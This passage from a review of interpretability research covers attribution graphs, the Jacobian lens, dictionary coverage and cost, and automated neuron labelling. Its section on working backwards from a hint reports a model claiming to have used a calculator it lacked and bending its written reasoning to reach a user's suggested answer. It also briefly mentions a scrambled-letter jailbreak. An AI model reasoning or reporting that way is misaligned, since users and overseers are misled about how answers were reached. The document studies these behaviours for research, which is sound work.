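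The swap shows that a representation of the state can determine the answer, but not how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. The split matters for predicting the model's mistakes, because a model that relies on the shortcut may fail on a less familiar city even if it can correctly name the state and its capital.

### A planned rhyme

Anthropic reports that the researchers set out to show that the model does not plan ahead. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They had expected it to improvise until the last word, where one group of features would favour words that rhyme and another would favour words that make sense.

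The graph contradicted them, because features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features might have had no effect on what followed, so the researchers changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The changes had an effect only at the line break.

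The planned word also affected the words that led up to it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a starving rabbit. Suppressing these features replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues then added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. They seem to have counted closely related words too, since one of the successes they show for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

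Someone without access to the model's internals could predict the ending quite well by sampling many completions of the line and counting the last words. The experiments at the line break show whether the model had selected the ending before it began the line, which sampling would not show.

### Adding 36 and 59

In Anthropic's graph for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku added the numbers using separate paths. One path worked with rough sizes and arrived at "the sum is near 92". Another used only the final digits and arrived at "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Anthropic describes two more obvious ways for a model to add two-digit numbers, recalling memorised sums and using the method taught in school, but Claude 3.5 Haiku used neither here.

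When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this longer exchange contained the same kinds of features as before, and no sign that the model carried a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and to do arithmetic by a separate process. Since both methods give 95, checking the model's sums would not reveal that its explanation was wrong.

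Parallel paths were not a new idea. Nikankin and others had already proposed that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. The graphs added a set of intermediate features that work like entries in a table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. There is a mathematical reason to expect a step like this. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly has an input of the form g(x) + h(y), where g and h are any two functions, and it follows that

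[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

Suppose a feature with a threshold of zero is meant to detect sums of 5. It must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. One step is therefore not enough to detect a sum. The same constraint applies to the transcoder's features, so the exact form of the table may partly result from using a transcoder.

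The interventions mostly supported the two paths. Suppressing the features for a final digit disrupted the final-digit path and left the estimate of the size mostly intact, while suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as it would if it kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such figures. The two paths appear to be real, but the graph did not reliably predict the digit after an intervention.

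### The same features on other prompts

A mechanism is more useful for prediction if it also operates on prompts unlike the one where researchers found it. Lindsey and colleagues looked for texts that activated the "6 plus 9" feature and found it active in some that did not look like arithmetic. One was an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year next. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected from the features' roles in sums.

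The researchers ran a similar test across languages. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced the features for finding opposites with features for finding synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, although only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

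The edit took effect only at about four times the features' natural strength, and the researchers used six times. Activations that strong might never occur on ordinary text, so the result is better evidence that the parts can work together than of how the model usually uses them. The main link from "opposite" to "large" also seemed to run through attention, which these graphs do not explain.

### Refusing by default

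When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of him, but it answered "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. The graphs suggested that a group of "can't answer" features was active by default on chat prompts, and that features for familiar people and known answers suppressed it. Anthropic calls this result counter-intuitive, although Ferrando and others had already found features for known and unknown names and shown that they affect whether a model treats a question as answerable.

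The researchers drew the Batkin graph first, suspected that a familiar name would suppress the refusal, and then looked for that suppression in the Jordan graph. They needed both prompts because an attribution graph shows only active features. On the Jordan prompt, the important "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, so they would normally have been missing from the graph.

Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport, such as chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal, which did not fit the explanation. Many interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' ordinary activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

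The same features helped to explain a mistake the model made without intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, those features were inactive and the model declined without intervention.

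If this explanation is right, we should expect invented answers to questions about people whose names the model recognises but about whom it has little other information. Anyone could test this without access to the model's internals by asking it about many people of varying fame. The study gives only one such case and does not estimate how often this mechanism causes invented answers.

### Working backwards from a hint

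The last case compares the reasoning a model writes with the computation that produced it. For one problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The graph is incomplete, however, so it may have missed one.

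In a third version, the user asked for help with the cosine problem and claimed to have got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, while the true value (in radians) is about 0.755. In the graph, features for the hinted 4 and for dividing by 5 led to 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate value that would produce it.

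Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, as expected from the graph. When the researchers changed the hint, the written reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested, while on the square root problem the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8, though with some second-guessing.

This second test needed no access to the model's internals, and on its own it would have raised strong suspicion that the reasoning followed the hint. From a single prompt, the graph also showed the step by which the hint entered the answer. However, Lindsey and colleagues say they had a clear guess about what they would find, so the case was much easier than checking a model for problems nobody has thought of. The graph could not show why the model attended to the hint.

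### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a different way to look for unspoken intermediate steps, called the Jacobian lens. It does not need a trained dictionary. For any activation, it lists the words that the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text.

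A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final layer changes when someone slightly nudges each number in an earlier one. On a single prompt, these rates mix up what an activation generally makes the model say with how the model happens to use it in that text. The researchers therefore average them over 1,000 prompts, over every token t in a prompt, and over the effects on that token and all later ones t′:

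Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

Multiplying an activation hₗ by Jₗ estimates its average effect on the final layer. The lens then applies the model's own last steps, in which norm rescales the vector, W_U turns it into scores for the tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens listed "halfway" and "done" at points along the way, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

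The lens also gives each word a direction in the activations, which allows a swap like the one from Texas to California. Take a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and suppose that an activation at some middle layer is

h = 3.0 v_spider + 0.2 v_ant + r

where the two vectors v are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and r is the part at right angles to both. Again the numbers are invented. The researcher exchanges the two coefficients and leaves r alone:

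h′ = 0.2 v_spider + 3.0 v_ant + r

If the model uses this representation to count the legs, its answer should change from eight to six, but if it gets "eight" another way, the answer should stay the same. The prompt is unchanged, so the test concerns a step that an outside observer could not edit directly.

The researchers claim more broadly that words found in this way belong to a small set of representations that the model can report and reason with. They call this set a workspace, after a neuroscience theory of conscious access, and take no position on whether the model has experiences. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Anthropic adds that the model can use one representation for several tasks. Once "France" is present, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

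In its basic form, the lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The output is also easy to read selectively. A 20-token prompt in a 60-layer model yields 1,200 ranked lists of words, and someone who searches that many lists will probably find a few apt words by chance. A swap guards against this if the researcher states the expected answer first. Outsiders can also try the method, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small reproduction on an open model.

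### From existence to frequency

Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, and they should be judged as such. One successful swap is enough to show that a state's representation can determine the answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the researchers chose the prompt and got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Estimates of how often a mechanism operates depend heavily on how one interprets the cases where it was not detected. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in about half of the poems examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. Even if every detection is correct, the model could have planned in anywhere from about half to all of these poems. The 70% success rate for adding a word does not narrow this range, because it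 measures how often the model follows a plan that the researchers supplied.

The prompts on which the method failed may also differ from those on which it worked. It fails when the important computation happens in attention, and it can fail on unusual text. In one attempted jailbreak, the user scrambled the letters of a request for malware. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. People who want to misuse a model have a reason to write prompts like this.

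Lindsey and colleagues say the method revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. This claim also needs care, because they did not formally register their predictions or run a blinded comparison. The rhyme example is the most convincing because they were looking for the opposite result.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for drawing attribution graphs on open models, so other researchers can now choose their own prompts. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. To estimate a frequency, researchers would have to sample the prompts at random before looking at any graphs and report every failure.

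Even then, a developer could not use the method to rule out dangerous behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues accept that finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

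## Measurements of coverage and cost

Finding nothing wrong in a model is stronger evidence of safety if the search covered most of what the model computes. Researchers measure coverage in several ways, and the results can't be combined into a single number. For example, a method may give some insight on many prompts but explain little of the computation on each, and a dictionary may reconstruct activations accurately without explaining attention.

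### Prompts that give insight

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying. Someone who samples prompts at random from ordinary use, or who needs to answer one particular question, could do much better or much worse.

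A graph can also give insight into a behaviour without coming close to fully explaining it. Lindsey and colleagues describe many of the features in their graphs as "boring", even in their successful cases. On an addition prompt, for example, many features represent only that the text is about numbers, and many others make the model more likely to output some number. These features are necessary, but they don't explain how the model gets the right number, so a researcher could label most of the graph correctly without finding that out.

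### Influence from error nodes

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from its error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to predict. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that starts at prompt tokens rather than error nodes. Completeness is the share of each node's direct incoming influence that comes from features or prompt tokens, averaged over the graph with more weight on the nodes that affect the output most.

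*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports scores for simplified graphs of two prompts about capital cities in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Average replacement was 0.53, meaning that almost half of the influence on the output came from outside the explanation. Average completeness was higher, at 0.83, as the explanation accounted for most of each node's input.

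The two scores differ so much because unexplained influence can enter at every step. If 83% of the influence at each step came from readable sources, about 57% (0.83³) would be readable from start to finish over three steps, and about 16% over ten. This is only a rough guide because real graphs contain paths of many lengths, but we should expect coverage to be worse when the model needs more internal steps to reach its answer.

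### Performance lost in reconstruction

Researchers can also replace a model's activations with reconstructions, let the model continue, and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a large set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models and use two measures:

FVU = average ‖x − x̂‖² / average ‖x − x̄‖²

Δ = loss with x̂ in place of x − loss of the original model

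The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, x̄. Δ measures how much using the reconstruction worsens next-token prediction. FVU was about the same for dictionaries of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but Δ was consistently higher for the residual stream. A reconstruction with low FVU can therefore still lose information that matters for next-token prediction.

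OpenAI published the best-known figure of this kind in 2024. It trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced those activations, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The gap looks smaller when measured in loss. If loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss only about 12% higher (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12).

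Later work replaced the MLPs in every layer at once, which lets errors accumulate from one layer to the next. Ameisen and colleagues built such a network with their largest transcoder. Without error nodes or other prompt-specific corrections, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts.

McDougall and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage by fine-tuning some dictionaries to limit both the reconstruction error and the change in the model's output probabilities. Such a dictionary is a better stand-in for the activations, but its small Δ is weaker evidence that it found the right features, because it was trained to keep Δ small. They note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

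The required coverage also depends on which outputs need explaining. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the part of a network, at a given size, that best approximates the full model's output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the model's most likely tokens. Reproducing the probabilities of the other tokens took many more nodes. An explanation that predicts the model's usual answer may therefore omit much of what determines its unusual ones. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand still appears about 1,000 times in a million samples.

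### Parts left out altogether

These scores all leave out the parts of a model's computation that a tool isn't designed to explain. The original attribution graphs copy the attention weights from the model, so they don't explain how the model computes them, even if the error nodes are empty.

We can estimate the size of this gap from the number of parameters. In the original transformer design, each layer has four attention matrices with d² entries each and two MLP matrices with 4d² entries each, where d is the length of the residual stream vector. Two of the attention matrices determine the attention weights, and they hold 2d² of the layer's 12d² parameters, or about a sixth. The share of behaviour that depends on them could be much larger, since a model that attends to the wrong word will usually give the wrong answer. Kamath and colleagues' later method explains some attention patterns,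 but it gives people more to read in every graph.

### Hours of human work

Anthropic reported that analysing a short prompt takes a few hours of work. Analysing the reasoning that models write before answering would take much longer, because it can run to thousands of words. If 50 words take two hours and effort grows in proportion to length, 5,000 words would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work.

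Each attribution graph explains the choice of only one output token. If explaining each word of a 5,000-word answer took two hours for every 50 words before it, explaining the whole answer would take about 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Nobody would do this, since most words in an answer are of no interest, but somebody has to choose which words matter before seeing their graphs.

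Researchers can reuse labels from one graph to the next, and Lindsey and colleagues found that a trained person could sometimes identify the key mechanisms in under ten minutes. AI systems can also do some of the labelling. These time savings depend on the same mechanisms recurring.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how often this happens. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks by changing the wording, the complexity or the subject. In one task, a prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what one box contains. The researchers searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. They scored the circuits by faithfulness:

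faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else disabled, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Just one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence worked on the other variant every time, so a change of wording does not always require a new explanation.

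An explanation can get a good faithfulness score even when it mixes several mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit that Rai and colleagues found for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, which suggests the two tasks use different mechanisms. When they searched on an equal mixture of both tasks, they got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits they found on each task alone. They recommend grouping the examples by the connections that matter in each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. This may give more accurate explanations, but it gives researchers more circuits to interpret.

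### Compute and storage

The tools also take a lot of compute and storage. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes Google DeepMind's first large set of dictionaries, which consists of more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features for the Gemma 2 models. Training them took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that this was about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, and that it also had to save about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk.

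Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that building it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters.

A dictionary with M features for activations of length n has about 2Mn parameters, because each feature needs one vector to detect it and another to write it back. In the 27-billion-parameter model, n is 5,376, so the largest dictionaries, with about a million features, have around 11 billion parameters for a single layer. Dictionaries of about 260,000 features for the residual stream at all 62 layers have roughly 175 billion parameters in total, more than six times as many as the model. Storing the activations for 8 billion tokens at one layer takes about 86 terabytes, at two bytes per number.

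Cross-layer transcoders require even more resources, because each feature can write to its own layer and to every later one. A model with 62 layers has 62 × 63 / 2 = 1,953 pairs of a layer to read from and a layer to write to, whereas separate transcoders need only 62. McDougall and colleagues kept the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers by skipping inactive features, but the number of parameters still grew with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

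A large developer can afford these one-off costs, since the same dictionary serves every prompt. Other researchers mostly depend on what the developers release. A new version of the model may need new dictionaries, although McDougall and colleagues saved time by using the base models' dictionaries as the starting point for the chat models' dictionaries.

### Do the features belong to the model?

This effort is worthwhile only if the features reflect the model and not just the training of the dictionary. One check is to retrain the dictionary from different random starting values. If the features are units of the model's computation, most of them should appear again in the second run.

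In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B from different starting values. With dictionaries of 131,000 features, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. The other features may still describe the model correctly. For example, one dictionary may have a feature for dogs where another has separate features for terriers and poodles. But a researcher who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary can't conclude that the model has no such concept, because another run might have produced one. McDougall and colleagues released some of their dictionaries in several versions with different starting values, so others can repeat the comparison.

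A stricter check is to apply the tool to a network that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters. The resulting features scored about as well on automated tests of readability as features from trained models. Critics compared this result to a well-known brain-imaging study in which careless statistics appeared to show activity in a dead salmon.

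The result is less strange than it sounds, because a random network still turns different tokens into different activations. A dictionary can therefore find a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday". The feature is readable because the text is, even though the network has learned nothing about days. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the paper, one commenter pointed out that researchers had trained autoencoders on networks with random weights before. The commenter also agreed with Leo Gao, who works on sparse autoencoders, that if the field had gone wrong, it was not for the reasons in this paper.

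Both sides can be right, because a readability score alone is not evidence of learned computation. Researchers also need to show that a feature is more abstract than those in a random network, or that changing it has the expected effect on the output.

### The case that neurons are already readable

These doubts about dictionaries would matter less if researchers could read the model's own neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that they mostly can. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped introduce the examples that convinced researchers that superposition occurs. He now thinks he misread those examples, though he calls his essay an informal working hypothesis.

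He says that most neurons that seem to have several unrelated meanings began with one function and then developed related ones, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only in its final state might think its meanings were unrelated.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from image models. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, an early image classifier, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. These changes should not have helped so much if neurons had mixed meanings because the network had too few of them to represent each concept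 separately. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks had broader meanings, such as one neuron for all kinds of car, but he did not find neurons that combined unrelated things.

He also reinterprets the most famous mixed neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as a detector of a pointed V shape. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new label improves on "animal faces and cars", which would wrongly exclude the pool tables and include the dobermann. But a person still had to notice the shape, and a flexible enough description could make almost any set of images look related.

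Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. He counted the two poles of each neuron separately, since a neuron can respond in a positive or a negative direction. About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

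### What the 90% measures

Many readers compared the 90% with a figure of about 2% from 2023, when Cammarata worked on automated explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons at OpenAI. The two figures come from different models and different tests, and Zvi Mowshowitz warns in his newsletter, thezvi, that they are not directly comparable.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations of about 307,000 neurons, and that only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity. A neuron can easily fail this test even if it activates strongly on only one topic. Suppose a neuron has a value of 10 on one token in a thousand, always in text about the Titanic, a value of 1 on 30% of tokens for assorted reasons, and 0 otherwise. The label "Titanic" is correct for every strong activation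 but explains only about 31% of the variance.

In a closer comparison reported by the Hindustan Times, Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. So most of the increase from 2% came from better tools and a different standard rather than newer models. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, which is small compared with the effect of changing the definition.

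Cammarata says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. In the sets he examined more closely, counting strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Weak activations bring in more distant associations. For example, the Titanic neuron in his essay responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", which his tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

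Nanda objects that this standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects could serve some dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Reading each neuron separately would not reveal the plan.

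Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, which makes about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron, so the remaining 2–4% is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. The audit does not cover attention, which has no neurons of this kind.

Even if nearly every neuron has a single meaning, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the network. The Alignment Forum post distinguishes having more features than dimensions from having neurons with several meanings. The 1.6 million neurons of Qwen3-32B all write to a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Cammarata's evidence counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, but it does not show that the residual stream is free of interference.

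Cammarata's result would still be useful if it holds up. Neurons are part of the model, so describing the model in terms of them introduces no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on a dictionary that might change between runs. He also expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. That would be the opposite of the growth in resources needed described above. But a label for when a neuron is active doesn't by itself predict what the model will do, and showing how much these labels help would require tests on new prompts.

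### Models trained to be easier to read

Developers could avoid part of this work by training models that are easier to interpret. One approach is to force most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. On simple tasks, the circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss. However, a sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times more compute than an ordinary one of equal ability. The researchers also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

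*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower cost for a different design. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to fill in hidden words. To give the model concepts that people can understand, they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

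The model has a concept module between its last transformer layer and the step that scores the next token. In simplified form, the module writes the final vector h as a sum of three parts, and the score of a token y splits in the same way:

h = k + u + r

score(y) = w_y · k + w_y · u + w_y · r

The vector k combines the directions of the named concepts, u combines unnamed directions that the model learned, and r is the remainder. The vector w_y is fixed for each token. Because the score is a sum, a researcher can calculate exactly how much each named concept contributed, or change a concept and calculate the direct effect on the score. The same calculations on an attribution graph are not guaranteed to be exact for the model it describes.

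The concept module takes up 4% of the model's parameters, and its designers expect the share to fall below 1% in the largest models. On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more training compute. This comparison does not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, since the models also differ in data and training methods. Madsen and colleagues provide better evidence from smaller experiments, in which they trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute. They found that the module lowered performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. They also report that larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder, though by measures they chose themselves.

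The exact calculation covers only the last step. The transformer layers before the module hold most of the parameters and determine which concepts are active. If the model refuses a harmless question about household chemicals, the module might show that a concept such as "poison" lowered the score of a helpful answer. Explaining why the layers activated "poison" would still require the tools described earlier, with the same gaps in coverage.

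## AI systems that label components and run experiments

Several research groups have proposed that AI systems should do the interpretability work that people do now. A person who spent five minutes on each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would need about 13 years of full-time work to label them all. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the 2023 project mentioned above, in which GPT-4 labelled these neurons. OpenAI wanted to automate alignment research and expected the labels to improve as its models did. Checking 307,200 labels by hand would also take too long, so the method needed an automatic way to tell good labels from bad ones.

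### Label, predict and score

OpenAI's method has three steps. First, GPT-4 reads texts that activate a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short label. Next, GPT-4 receives only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. Finally, a program computes the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

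Here ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and guessing would give a score of 0.

Suppose a neuron responds to the word "October", and its activations on four tokens are (0, 0, 8, 1). The second token is "March" and the third is "October". Given the label "October", GPT-4 might predict (0, 1, 9, 0), which scores about 0.98. Given the broader label "names of months", it might predict (0, 9, 9, 0), which scores about 0.52. The score drops because the broader label leads GPT-4 to wrongly predict a strong response to "March".

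Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting. People still wrote better labels than GPT-4. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's responses to them. Later systems developed this idea much further.

Even a correct label of this kind describes only the text that activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The label "full stops" fits in both cases, but removing the neuron would have a different effect in each.

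### What a high score can hide

The example above exposed the broad label only because the test text happened to contain "March". Researchers have usually tested labels on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, mixed with random texts. The strongest texts for this neuron all contain "October", and few random texts contain any month, so the label "names of months" would score well. If a neuron instead responds to every month but most strongly to October, the label "October" will pass the same test even though it is too narrow.

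Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured this problem on sparse autoencoder features. Labels based only on the texts that activated a feature most strongly worked well for ruling out texts that did not activate it, but were much less accurate on texts that activated it weakly. Labels based on texts from the whole range of activations covered more cases and scored better on average, although some were too vague to be useful.

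They also introduced scores that take less compute and measure how well a label can be used to sort texts. In detection, a language model reads the label and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The embedding score uses a small model to measure how similar the label is to each passage. People rated the labels of 81 features so that these scores could be compared with human judgement.

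| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Cost of scoring 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (OpenAI's method) | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | About $50 |

The first three costs are for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Writing the labels cost about $20 per 100,000 features, so checking them by detection cost roughly 30 times as much.

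A good detection score can overstate how well a label predicts when a feature will activate in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not, but in ordinary text fewer than one passage in 10,000 activates a typical feature. Suppose a label sorts both kinds correctly 95% of the time. Among a million ordinary passages, about 100 activate the feature. The label would correctly pick out about 95 of them, but it would also wrongly pick out about 50,000 passages that do not activate the feature.

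None of these scores measures what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed another, which they call intervention scoring:

S = average[log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

In this formula, z is a label for the feature's effect, i is text the model writes while researchers change the feature, and g is text it writes without the change. A second model estimates p, the probability of the label given the text. If the change makes the label four times as likely, the pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4. Researchers have to compare features at the same intervention strength, because a strong enough change can make the model produce the same words whatever the prompt, and that effect is trivial to describe.

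In Gemma 2 9B, this approach explained a feature with a detection score of only 0.6. No simple description fitted the texts that activated the feature, but activating it made the model write words related to reputation. Features with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency to have higher intervention scores. A low score on activating text may therefore mean that researchers tried to explain what activates a feature when they should have explained how it affects the model's output. A high score is also little help in predicting what will happen if they change the feature.

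### Scores that change between runs

A score should also come out roughly the same when researchers repeat the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this for features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using a measure called the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the variance between features is 1 and the variance between repeated scores for the same feature is 3, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.25. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor.

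When the texts used were a different random set of activating texts from the same collection, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for simulation scores was −0.02 on Pythia and −0.05 on Apertus. For detection, the most stable score overall in the study, it was 0.18 and 0.07. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording a label made much less difference, with an ICC of 0.86 or more for simulation. The average score over all features was also fairly steady, so readers of a paper that reports only averages would not see how much the scores of individual features vary between draws.

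A low ICC can also occur when features are about equally easy to label and so differ little. The study used at most 267 features per condition and a single scoring model. Still, anyone who picks the best-explained features after one run, perhaps for steering, may be picking mostly by chance.

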